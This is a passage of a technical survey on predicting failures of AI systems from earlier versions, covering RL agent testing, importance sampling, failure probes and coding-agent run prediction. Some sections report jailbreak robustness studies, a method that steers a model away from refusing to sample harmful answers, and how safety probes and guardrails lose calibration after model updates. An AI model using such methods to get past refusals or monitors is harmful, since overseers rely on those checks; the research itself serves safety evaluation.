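The steps after the first need no labels, so the method can react as soon as the changes come in. But without labels, it can detect only covariate shift. The predictor stays the same, so its explanation for a given change does too, and the explanations can shift only if the features of the incoming changes do. If small changes to old files became riskier but otherwise looked the same, the detector would miss the added risk.

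The researchers used 20 open-source projects. Nobody knows when drift happened in them, so the researchers compared their method's alarms with those of detectors that, unlike theirs, use labels. They scored each method on how rarely it raised false alarms, how quickly it detected drift and how much drift it missed. For comparison, they also ran a version of their method that uses the raw features instead of the explanations.

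The better of the two explanation algorithms beat the raw features on four of 18 projects, lost on five and tied on nine when both were judged against the detector that tracks the error rate. It won on ten and lost on five when the researchers first balanced the data by adding artificial buggy changes. But they didn't test the raw features on balanced data, so the improvement may come from the balancing rather than the explanations.

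The label-based alarms may also be a poor standard for judging other methods. With its default settings, the Page-Hinkley test signaled drift at almost the same points in every project, which can't be right for 20 unrelated projects. The researchers made the test less sensitive and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that alarms at regular intervals are probably false. By that rule, the error-rate detector's 12 listed alarms for WordPress look doubtful, because seven of the 11 gaps between them are exactly 29 groups long. This would happen if the test restarted after each alarm and went off again as soon as it could. A method could therefore agree with these alarms without detecting drift.

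### Predictors built on language models

The aging results above come from small predictors that use a few numbers describing each change. According to *ReDef* (2025), the field has since moved from hand-picked features like these to deep learning and, more recently, to language models trained on code. *KG-Commit* (2026), which presents a predictor for changes arriving in a stream, notes that several studies have questioned whether more complex models are always necessary.

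These predictors may not age at the same rate as the small ones. They could age faster because a language model processes the code itself, including function and library names, which, unlike the number of changed lines, can fall out of use. They could also age more slowly because the model was trained on code from many projects and may depend less on one team's habits.

Testing this fairly is harder than it was for logistic regression, because the language model has already been trained on other data. If it was trained on public code in 2025, that data may well include the fixes for bugs that programmers introduced into OpenStack in 2013. If researchers then train the model further on changes from 2012 and test it on changes from 2013, their experiment is in time order, but the original training data may already contain some of the answers. It would be safer for researchers to test only on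 changes made after that data ends, and to wait long enough for people to find the bugs.

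## Predicting a trained agent's failures from its earlier versions

Bugs were common enough in those software projects for a predictor to learn from each project's own recent history. A fully trained AI agent may fail so rarely that a predictor has almost nothing to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead trained a predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed far more often. Their experiments at the AI laboratory DeepMind are the clearest case in which old failures predicted new ones.

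The agents learned two simulated tasks through reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. In one, the agent drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it balanced a humanoid body and failed if the body fell over. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the input is whatever the tester can set before it starts, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting pose. Everything else is left to chance, so the agent can succeed in one episode and fail in the next with the same input.

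The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who drew poses at random would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent's whole training took. Training a predictor on that agent's own falls would take many times more episodes.

### Learning from weaker versions

Developers can log the input and outcome of every training episode with almost no extra work. Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on these logs. For each episode, the predictor received the input x and a description θ of the version of the agent that had faced it. The description included how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions to make it try new things. They used only the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes, which excluded the beginning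 of training, when the agent failed very often.

The method assumes that the earlier versions fail in related ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the failure probability splits into two factors:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here g is the difficulty of the input, which is the same for every version, and h is the version's overall tendency to fail. If an earlier version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes yields 1,000 times as many failures, so the predictor can learn g much sooner. Its estimate of h will probably be wrong for the final agent, but that error multiplies every score by the same number and so doesn't change the ranking.

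Suppose there are only two starting poses, leaning and upright, and they are equally common. The table shows how often the humanoid falls from each.

| | Leaning | Upright |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Final version, same difficulty | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Final version, difficulty swapped | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A predictor trained on the earlier version predicts a 10% chance of a fall from the leaning pose and 1% from the upright pose. In the second row, both predictions are 1,000 times too high, but they rank the poses correctly. A tester who always starts from the leaning pose needs 10,000 episodes on average to see a fall, against about 18,000 with poses chosen at random. In the third row, the final version is just as safe overall, but training has mostly fixed the falls from the leaning pose. The same tester now needs 100,000 episodes on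 average and would see a fall sooner by choosing poses at random.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that real agents don't follow the formula exactly. With enough examples in the logs, their predictor could also learn some interactions between x and θ, such as leaning poses becoming safe faster than upright ones. But it could not predict a kind of failure that no earlier version had shown.

### Searching for a failure

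To find a failure, their program drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one the predictor scored highest, and repeated this with a fresh draw until the agent failed. Scoring an input takes far less time than running an episode. Fresh draws keep the search from relying on a single input, which the agent might handle well despite its high score. With a perfect predictor, repeatedly testing the riskiest input would be fastest.

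The search took a median of 5 episodes to find a driving failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. This cut the expected search time for the humanoid from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Choosing from ten times as many candidates reduced the medians to 3 episodes for driving and 11 for the humanoid.

These results correspond to a lift of about 200 in driving and 3,000 for the humanoid. A lift of 3,000 means that the top 0.01% of poses accounted for very roughly 30% of the falls, though most falls still started from lower-ranked poses.

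### Estimating how often the agent fails

Measuring the failure rate requires tests of those other poses too. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, the general name for selecting some inputs more often and correcting with inverse weights. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of methods for testing automated driving, describes the technique as common in simulation studies. Their version works as follows:

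1. Draw an input from the ordinary distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted risk. Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the agent on the inputs kept, and count each failure as 1/√f(x).
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large ordinary sample.

An input with 100 times the predicted risk is therefore 10 times as likely to get through step 2. The square root comes from minimizing the variance of the estimate. For a rare failure with probability f, the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is about √f, and extra tests help most where results vary most. With the two poses above, this method matches the precision of random sampling with about a fifth fewer tests if each pose's difficulty stays the same, but needs about twice as many if the poses swap difficulty.

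As with any inverse weighting, a bad predictor doesn't bias the estimate as long as every input that can fail has some chance of selection. Let p(x) be how often an input normally occurs, q(x) how often the tester selects it, and f\*(x) its true failure probability. Each failure has weight p(x)/q(x), so the average result is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f^*(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f^*(x)$$

which is the true failure rate. The predictor affects only q, and q cancels.

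An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose sharp left turns and sharp right turns each make up 1% of tracks, and the agent crashes on 4% of each and never crashes elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.08%. The predictor correctly gives left turns a 4% risk but gives right turns 0.0004%, the same as the safe tracks. Out of 1,000 tests chosen using these scores, about 500 will be left turns and only five will be right turns.

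In about four out of five such test runs, the tester sees no crash on a right turn and reports a rate of about 0.04%, half the true value. In most of the others, the tester sees one such crash, which adds 0.2 percentage points and raises the reported rate to about 0.24%, three times the true value. The low estimates look trustworthy because each is based on about 20 observed crashes with similar weights.

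Uesato and colleagues also measured the true failure rates by brute force, with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, so they could check whether the predictor had badly underrated some common type of failure. They counted how many episodes each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repeated trials. In driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. The estimates would have scattered much more widely if the predictor had badly underrated a common type of failure.

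The method also helped choose which version to use. The humanoid's failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so the last version wasn't necessarily the safest. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 saved versions by random testing, 36 never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version they chose with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose by random testing.

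Developers of a real system usually have no brute-force estimate to check the predictor against. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel with the predictor's. If the random tests find at least several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those tests. Otherwise, the tester uses the predictor's estimate. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone. It protects against a useless predictor when failures are fairly common, but gives little protection when they are very rare. For example, an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes has about a one-in-eight chance of falling in 15,000 random ones.

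They also made the humanoid predictor more cautious by raising its scores for poses unlike any in its training data. This should help with unfamiliar poses, but not with familiar ones that used to be safe.

### Replaying old failures

A simpler approach is to rerun the inputs that failed during training, without a predictor. Uesato and colleagues tried this, starting with the most recent failures. For the median humanoid agent, it took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the poses that had led to falls during training caused a fall again.

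Rerunning earlier failures also found no failures in the final driving agents. The agents had trained on unusually hard tracks, so fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused failures could occur in the test, and the final agents completed all of them. Yet testing the situations picked by the predictor, which was trained on failures from the same training process, produced a crash within about five episodes. The agents had learned to handle particular tracks and poses but still had the underlying weakness. A developer who only reran old failures would have wrongly concluded that the agents were safe.

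Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, got different results with less reliable agents. They tested a parking agent, a walking humanoid and a driving agent, which each failed on about 1 in 100 random inputs. With 100 inputs chosen by the method of Uesato and colleagues, they found 13 failures for parking, 1 for the humanoid and 5 for driving. Replaying training failures found 31, 1 and 13, so it was clearly better for parking and driving.

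They then trained more robust agents on easier versions of the tasks. Replay found only 1, 1 and 2 failures in these agents, about the same as random testing for parking and the humanoid. But a predictor still helped if it learned from near misses as well as failures, using measures such as how far the car had strayed from the centre of the road. Combined with a search that alters inputs step by step to raise their predicted risk, it found 3, 12 and 10 failures. Replay seems to work while an agent still has the weaknesses it showed in training, and a predictor can remain useful for longer.

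The lifts of 13, 1 and 5 are also far below those of Uesato and colleagues, partly because failures were more common, so even a perfect ranking could not have had a lift above about 100. The predictors also had much less to learn from, only 194 to 270 training failures per task.

### Rerunning the training log on the final agent

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption more directly. It took inputs logged during the training of similar parking, humanoid and driving agents and reran them on the final agents. Only 2% to 10% of the outcomes changed, but most inputs pass both times, so this figure could be low even if many of the failures changed. The table gives rough shares calculated from the paper's counts, and the AUC of the paper's own predictor on the old and new outcomes.

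| Task | Old failures that now pass | New failures that used to pass | AUC, old outcomes | AUC, new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 60% | 30% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Humanoid | 59% | 57% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Driving | 38% | 44% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A list of the humanoid's old failures would have missed more than half of its current ones, but the predictor ranked the current failures almost as well as the old ones. This is to be expected if each input's difficulty stays about the same and chance decides many individual outcomes.

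Chance may explain much of the switching between failing and passing. Biagiola and Tonella ran each humanoid and driving input ten times because those simulators don't give the same result every time. If an input fails in 40% of episodes with every version of the agent, 60% of its failures will become passes on a later version even though the agent hasn't improved on it. Xu and colleagues ran each input once and acknowledge that such outcomes are noisy. Running each input several times on both an old version and the final one would separate chance from real change.

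This test was also milder than the original, because the final agents failed about as often as the earlier versions in the log. The humanoid's failure rate was 7.0% in the log and 6.6% for the final agent, and the driving agent's rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. The results therefore don't show whether a ranking would still hold after a thousandfold improvement.

The predictor in this study learns from the whole record of each episode. Given a new input, it simulates step by step how the agent would act and how the situation would develop, and estimates whether the episode would end in failure. When ten such predictors were averaged, the top 50 of 3,000 random candidates included 6.6 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. Ten ordinary classifiers, which learn only from inputs and outcomes, found 2.7, 14.3 and 6.4 respectively. Random testing found fewer than one in parking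 and driving, and at most four for the humanoid.

Xu and colleagues counted a failure as new only if the same input had not already failed in the log. Some search methods start from known failures and alter them, which can produce repeats. In one such search on the driving task, 33 of about 37 failures were exact copies of old ones. Biagiola and Tonella's highest count, 42 failures out of 100 driving inputs, came from a search of this type and may include repeats. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends their method to look for inputs that differ from one another as well as inputs likely to fail.

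The ranking was less accurate when the inputs also changed. For parking spaces that never appeared as targets in the training log, the AUC dropped to 0.63.

### From one driving system to another

The self-driving company Waymo tried the idea across different driving systems. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor on simulated collisions and near misses from several planners, the programs that decide how a car moves. The predictor scored ten-second stretches of recorded driving without any information about the planner, so it could learn only the shared difficulty g. The team then applied it to a substantially different planner, on driving recorded at least six months later. The new planner's collision rate rose clearly with the predicted difficulty.

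Some of that success may have come from recognizing empty roads. In about half of a random sample of recordings, nothing was moving except Waymo's car, and in another quarter the other road users were not necessarily close enough to matter. Bronstein and colleagues mention that a simple rule for removing such recordings might replace the predictor. They also didn't compare the predictor with one trained on the new planner's own failures, so it's unclear how much the transfer reduced accuracy.

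*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) assumes less about what driving systems have in common. It treats a new vehicle's failure probabilities as a weighted average of those of several known vehicle models, ranging from aggressive to conservative. Changing the weights can change how situations rank by failure probability, as it should if cautious and aggressive cars crash in different places. But a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, so the method can't represent a vehicle that is safer than every known model in the same situation.

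*Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) treats difficulty as specific to each vehicle. It runs the current version on a random sample of scenarios and trains a new predictor on the results. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) updates its predictor after each trial of the robot under test. Both avoid relying on old versions, but they need the system under test to fail often enough in a small sample. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) model the results of many robot control programs on many tasks together, so that a trial of one program also informs predictions about others.

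*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) found that reusing what testers had learned from earlier versions beat starting from scratch on four problems in driving and simple grid worlds. It does not establish when reuse is likely to work.

### Weakening a language model on purpose

Researchers have used a related idea with language models, deliberately making a weaker version to study failures that depend on chance rather than on the prompt, like the rare insecure code in the token example. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights of a copy of the model until the copy produces the unwanted output much more often. They sample from the copy and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Both probabilities are easy to calculate because a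 language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment it produces.

In tests with events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the work of adjusting the copy. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small early language model, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. The events were also simple, such as a certain token appearing in the output, because the researchers needed events whose true probability they could establish independently.

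*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the approach to harmful answers. Its method shifts the model's internal activity away from refusing without changing the weights. Yang and colleagues report that this made sampling 10 to 20 times as efficient for harmful outputs with a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

In both methods, the weights correct for any difference between the weakened copy's failure rate and the original's, but the copy must still fail in all the ways the original can. Training may push the copy towards a few kinds of bad output that are easy to find, and the sample may then contain none of the others. As with the right turns, the tester would see many failures and still report a rate that is too low.

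## Scores computed from the model under test

The AI failure predictors described so far learned from earlier or different versions of the target model. A tester can instead compute a score from numbers the target model itself produces while processing an input. This requires running at least part of the model on every input in the pool, so these scores reduce human judging more than computing. They work well for an image classifier, which takes a fraction of a second per image while a person has to supply the correct label. They are less useful for a coding agent that costs more than a dollar per task.

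### Uncertain outputs

A classifier outputs a probability for each possible answer, and a tester can check the least certain answers first. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, describe several ways to measure this uncertainty. A popular one is the Gini score, which adds up the squares of the probabilities and subtracts the total from 1:

$$\text{Gini}(x) = 1 - \sum_{i} p_i(x)^2$$

Suppose a classifier sorts photos into cats, dogs and foxes, and each photo's score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For one photo the classifier outputs probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so the score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.185. For another it outputs 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the score is 1 − (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625) = 0.655, close to the maximum of 0.667 for three classes. The tester checks the second photo first because its score is higher. Simpler scores use only the highest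 probability, or the gap between the highest two, and would put these photos in the same order.

The formula contains nothing learned from past failures, so it doesn't need to change when developers update the classifier. The tester recomputes the scores from the new version's probabilities. But the formula fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the classifier gives a photo of a fox a 0.98 probability of being a dog and 0.01 for each alternative, the score is 0.039 and the photo ends up near the bottom of the ranking. An update can make such errors more common, and the recomputed scores won't show it.

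### Distance from the training data

Some confident errors occur on inputs that are unlike anything in the training data, so another approach is to measure how unusual an input is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, combine this with a measure of uncertainty. They describe each input by the numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer, and compare these with the same numbers for the training examples:

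1. The ambiguity score compares the predicted class with its strongest rival. It is high if the rival's training examples are about as close to the input as those of the predicted class.
2. The atypicality score is high if the input is far from most training examples of the predicted class, even if every other class is farther away.
3. A weighted average combines the two after rescaling, usually with 80% of the weight on ambiguity.

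A photo of an animal that looks half cat and half dog is ambiguous. A photo of a fox in a costume might be atypical but not ambiguous, because the fox looks slightly like a dog and nothing like a cat.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four image and two text datasets. Each came in a clean version, a corrupted one (with blur or typing errors, for example) and an adversarial one, in which half the inputs came from programs that alter an input to cause an error. They scored each ranking by how early the failures appear in it. The score is roughly 100 minus the average position of the failures, as a percentage of the list, so a random order scores about 50. The combined method came first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. These are the results for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes:

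| | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 83.7 | 54.8 | 51.6 |
| Ambiguity and atypicality | 87.5 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

Part of the drop on corrupted images may come from the measure. If a model failed on 80% of the images, for example, even a perfect ranking would score only 60, because the failures would fill most of the list. The adversarial images give clearer evidence of a poor ranking, because the Gini score was hardly better than a random order while the combined method reached 66.8 on the same images. On adversarial text the Gini score still did well, at 76 and 83, and the combined method added at most about two points.

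Ranking a dataset by the Gini score took less than a tenth of a second once the model had produced its probabilities. The combined method took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes. After an update, the tester would have to run the training data through the new model again, because the numbers in its layers change. The tester wouldn't need new examples of failures, but outside testers of a commercial model rarely have the training data. The method also works only for models that choose from a fixed list of classes, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's free-text answers.

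### Probes that predict failure

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input. To build one that predicts failure, a tester runs the model on some inputs, judges the answers, and trains the probe to tell the activations of failures from those of successes.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained such probes on five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took science, commonsense and reading questions with known answers and damaged the wording by deleting words, replacing them with words like "the", shuffling letters or inserting irrelevant sentences. The probes used only the first layer's activations at the end of the prompt, and their mean AUC was 0.78. The models failed on 57.6% to 76.6% of the tenth of prompts that the probes rated most likely to cause failure,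 and those prompts accounted for 16.4% to 33.4% of all failures.

Dividing the last range by the lift shows that the models failed on at least 17% of all the prompts. Failures this common make a probe easy to train and limit how high the lift can go, so the results are weak evidence about rare failures. The prompts also ranged from lightly to completely damaged. Another probe on the same layer distinguished damaged science questions from intact ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97. Some of the failure probe's success may therefore come from recognizing badly damaged prompts, which counting misspelled words could partly do.

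This probe does save computation. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models, the tester needs to run only the first of 64 layers and doesn't have to generate an answer.

### Predicting failure from the prompt alone

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, train a classifier to predict whether the target model will fail, using the probabilities that model assigns to the input text. The target model has to process the input, but the method doesn't use its activations or answers. Each token (a word or word fragment) has a surprisal, which is −log₂ of its probability given the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The classifier's features are the average and maximum surprisal of a sentence, along with related measures.

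They tested seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets of figurative language, with tasks such as deciding whether an idiom was meant literally. They report F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100. The small models' high scores are hard to interpret. For one model with a billion parameters, the full method and all three simple baselines scored 98.9 on one dataset. All four probably labeled every input a failure, which gives that score if the model fails about 98% of the time.

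The largest model is a better test. On four of the datasets the baselines scored 0, and the new features scored between 6 and 34 with the better of two classifiers. Features that focus on the figurative phrase raised this to between 12 and 40, but they require someone to mark the phrase first. So the prompt contains some information about failure, but not enough to predict it well for the more capable models tested.

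### What an update does to a probe

An updated model computes different activations, so a probe trained on the old ones may give wrong results. The best evidence comes from probes trained for a different task, recognizing safety-relevant prompts such as harmful requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on two open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes on the new versions, covering 2,520 combinations.

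Fine-tuning degraded probes far more often than quantization did. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. Probes refitted to the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the activations still contained most of the information the probes needed.

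Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. The tester runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a function that converts the new model's activations into the old model's, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The probes for personal information, which had lost the most, returned to about their original AUC.

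This repair may work less well for a probe that predicts failure. A harmful request is still harmful after an update, so the old labels remain correct, but the updated model may fail on different inputs. If the tester only converts the new model's activations, the old probe will predict which inputs the old model would have failed on. To predict the new model's failures, the tester has to judge some of its answers and refit the probe. The classifier that Mi and colleagues trained on surprisal also has to be refitted on newly judged answers, although its inputs keep their meaning, since 3 bits of surprisal is a probability of 1/8 in any model.

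A probe that still ranks prompts well after a model update may need a new cut-off. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones and tested them on 16 publicly released model updates. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A tester who works down the ranking until the budget runs out would hardly notice that change, but one who tests everything above a fixed score would have about 15 times as many harmless prompts to check.

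### Hard task, weak model or unlucky run

A coding agent can fail because the task is hard, because the underlying model is weak, or because something went wrong in that run. Many recent predictors score a run in progress so that developers can stop or restart it if it is likely to fail. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) investigated which of these causes the predictors detect.

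An example from a related study, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, shows why a high AUC doesn't answer this. An agent tried two software tasks ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor knows only which task is harder and gives every run of a task the same score. There are 10 failed runs and 10 successful ones, which makes 100 pairs:

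- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In one pair it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs both runs are of the same task, so the scores are tied and each pair counts as half.

The AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the predictor uses no information about individual runs. If the tester compares only runs of the same task, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50.

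Shi and Assunção applied this idea to seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model tried the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified once, and 994 of the 3,492 runs with usable results failed. They trained predictors on the text of the runs, which includes the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output. The main predictors used word frequencies, and some of the others used a small fine-tuned language model. None received the issue text or the name of the model being tested.

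They compared these predictors with two scores that use no information from the run. The difficulty score is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, and the model score is the model's failure rate on other issues. They then calculated AUC separately for different types of pairs of failed and successful runs. Within an issue, the failed run usually comes from the model that is weaker overall, but sometimes it comes from the stronger one, which they call an upset. The table gives the AUCs for the 2,840 runs that were still going after 20 steps.

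| Score | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's failure rate | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Both together | 0.929 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.317 |
| Predictor, last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Predictor, whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

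Difficulty alone did far better than the predictors on all pairs, 99.66% of which compare different issues. The last two columns compare runs of the same issue, and a predictor that detects trouble in a run should score above 0.5 in both. The predictors scored above 0.5 when the weaker model failed but below 0.5 when the stronger one did, so they were mostly recognizing which models tend to fail. They could do this without the model's name because models differ in how they write and work.

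Shi and Assunção also added each predictor's score to the difficulty and model scores. For the predictor that used the whole run so far, this lowered AUC by 0.001, and none of the 18 versions they tried made a meaningful difference. They tested only one benchmark and text-only predictors, so activations might still contain additional information.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested that possibility too, using data in which the same model repeats the same task. Early in a run, their text predictors, several published systems and probes on activations all had AUCs of about 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. For three older Llama models, which failed on 83% of their runs, the AUC reached 0.65 after 20 turns, but for Qwen3-Coder-480B, which failed on 52%, it stayed at about 0.50 later in the run. The AUCs may be low because whatever decides the outcome often hasn't happened yet when the prediction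 is made.

This is a problem for developers who want to stop failing runs early, but less of one for testers choosing which tasks to run. Those testers want the hard tasks, so their ranking should capture difficulty. Predictors computed during a run are an inefficient way to measure it, because they need 20 steps of every run and still rank the runs much less well than the difficulty score. However, the difficulty score requires other models to have tried the same issues.

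Of the three causes, difficulty should carry over best to a new model. In another dataset that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, the benchmark's creators had sorted the tasks into three levels of difficulty. Seventeen models failed on 31%, 71% and 96% of runs at the three levels. Predicting failure from a task's level and subject alone gave an AUC of 0.826 across all runs, and adding the model's identity raised it only to 0.845. A label that people assign in advance doesn't go out of date when the model changes, though it becomes less useful once a model solves nearly everything at every level.

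The new model has its own overall failure rate, so the old model's rate does not apply to it. As in the formula of Uesato and colleagues, a different overall rate changes the predicted probabilities but not their ranking. A tester can estimate the new rate from a random sample of tasks.

That holds only if models mostly find the same tasks hard. Shi and Assunção checked this with two older Llama models that had tried each of 522 issues at least four times. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better on particular issues, a pattern that appeared repeatedly on about 15 issues. This is encouraging for rankings based on difficulty, but two models from the same family probably have more in common than an old model and its replacement from another developer.

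When a model fails a task by chance, that failure doesn't help predict whether even the same model will fail on its next run. As with the simulated agents, the tester has to repeat a task to separate chance from difficulty, which leaves less of the budget for other tasks.

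## Retraining the same model from a different random seed

Chance affects training as well as individual runs. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, starts with random weights and uses the text in a shuffled order. A number called the seed determines both. If a developer retrains the model on the same data with a different seed, the new model usually scores about as well overall, but it may fail on different inputs.

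Every model that developers pretrain from scratch includes the effect of a different random seed along with the intended changes, even though few developers would repeat a pretraining run just to get an equivalent model. This limits how well an old model's failures can predict a new model's. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for one type of failure, in which the model answers a harmful request it should refuse.

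### 150 models that differ in known ways

They started from DataDecide, a public collection of small language models pretrained on 25 data recipes. The recipes are sets of training text that differ in how their sources were chosen and filtered. For each recipe, the collection includes three models with 1 billion parameters, each pretrained from a different seed.

Chang and colleagues then post-trained each of these 75 models twice, using the same examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Post-training is the shorter stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

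Each model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times. The prompts came from public test sets, and each contains a harmful request worded to get past safety training. An automatic judge, WildGuard, labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and every non-refusal counted as a failure. A model's failure profile is the set of its failure rates on each prompt.

To compare two models, the researchers correlated their profiles. A correlation of 1 means that the failure rates rise and fall together exactly from prompt to prompt, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Twenty answers give only a rough failure rate, though. A prompt that fails half the time in the long run will often fail 8 or 12 times out of 20, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers removed this effect with a standard correction:

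$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here r_ab is the measured correlation between models a and b, and ρ is each model's reliability, which is how closely its profile would match a second profile from 20 fresh answers. To estimate ρ, they computed the correlation h between each model's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. Each half has only 10 answers, so they converted h to the value expected for 20, which is 2h/(1 + h). In one data recipe, models that differed only in post-training had a measured correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of about 0.98.

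### New post-training, new pretraining and new data

The table gives the average corrected correlations. The last column covers 1,212 of the prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 reusable templates. For these, the researchers also subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, leaving only the effect specific to each combination.

| What differs between the two models | All prompts | Particular combinations |
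|---|---|---|
| Order of post-training examples | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| Pretraining run, same data | 0.811 | 0.421 |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 0.365 |

Repeating the post-training barely changed where a model failed. A new pretraining run changed it noticeably, and using different data as well added little. The pretraining run mattered more than the data in all 25 recipes, although Chang and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the data would matter at least as much.

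If all the profiles vary by similar amounts, the correlation between two profiles is the share of the variation that they have in common. On that assumption, about 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all the models, 3% comes from the data, 17% from the particular pretraining run and less than 2% from the order of the post-training examples.

So an old profile is still a good guide after a new pretraining run, and averaging profiles from several earlier runs would give a better one. On the same assumption, the average of three earlier runs would correlate with a new run at about 0.87, compared with 0.81 for a single earlier run. Averaging more runs would raise the correlation to at most 0.90, because the remaining variation is specific to the new run.

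The last column of the table suggests that general patterns carry over better than specific cases. Some templates and some requests cause more failures in almost every model, but which template works unusually well with which request depends heavily on the pretraining run. A predictor that scores templates and requests separately should therefore keep more of its accuracy than one that memorizes combinations.

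### Starting again from the same seed

A developer probably can't recover an old failure profile just by reusing the seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the pretraining runs twice, with the same initial weights and data order. After post-training, the failure profiles of models from different runs among these three had an average correlation of 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data than to the 0.985 for models that share a pretraining run.

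Runs from the same seed probably differ because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a short test, such runs differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. After all 69,369 steps of full training, the first repeat's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

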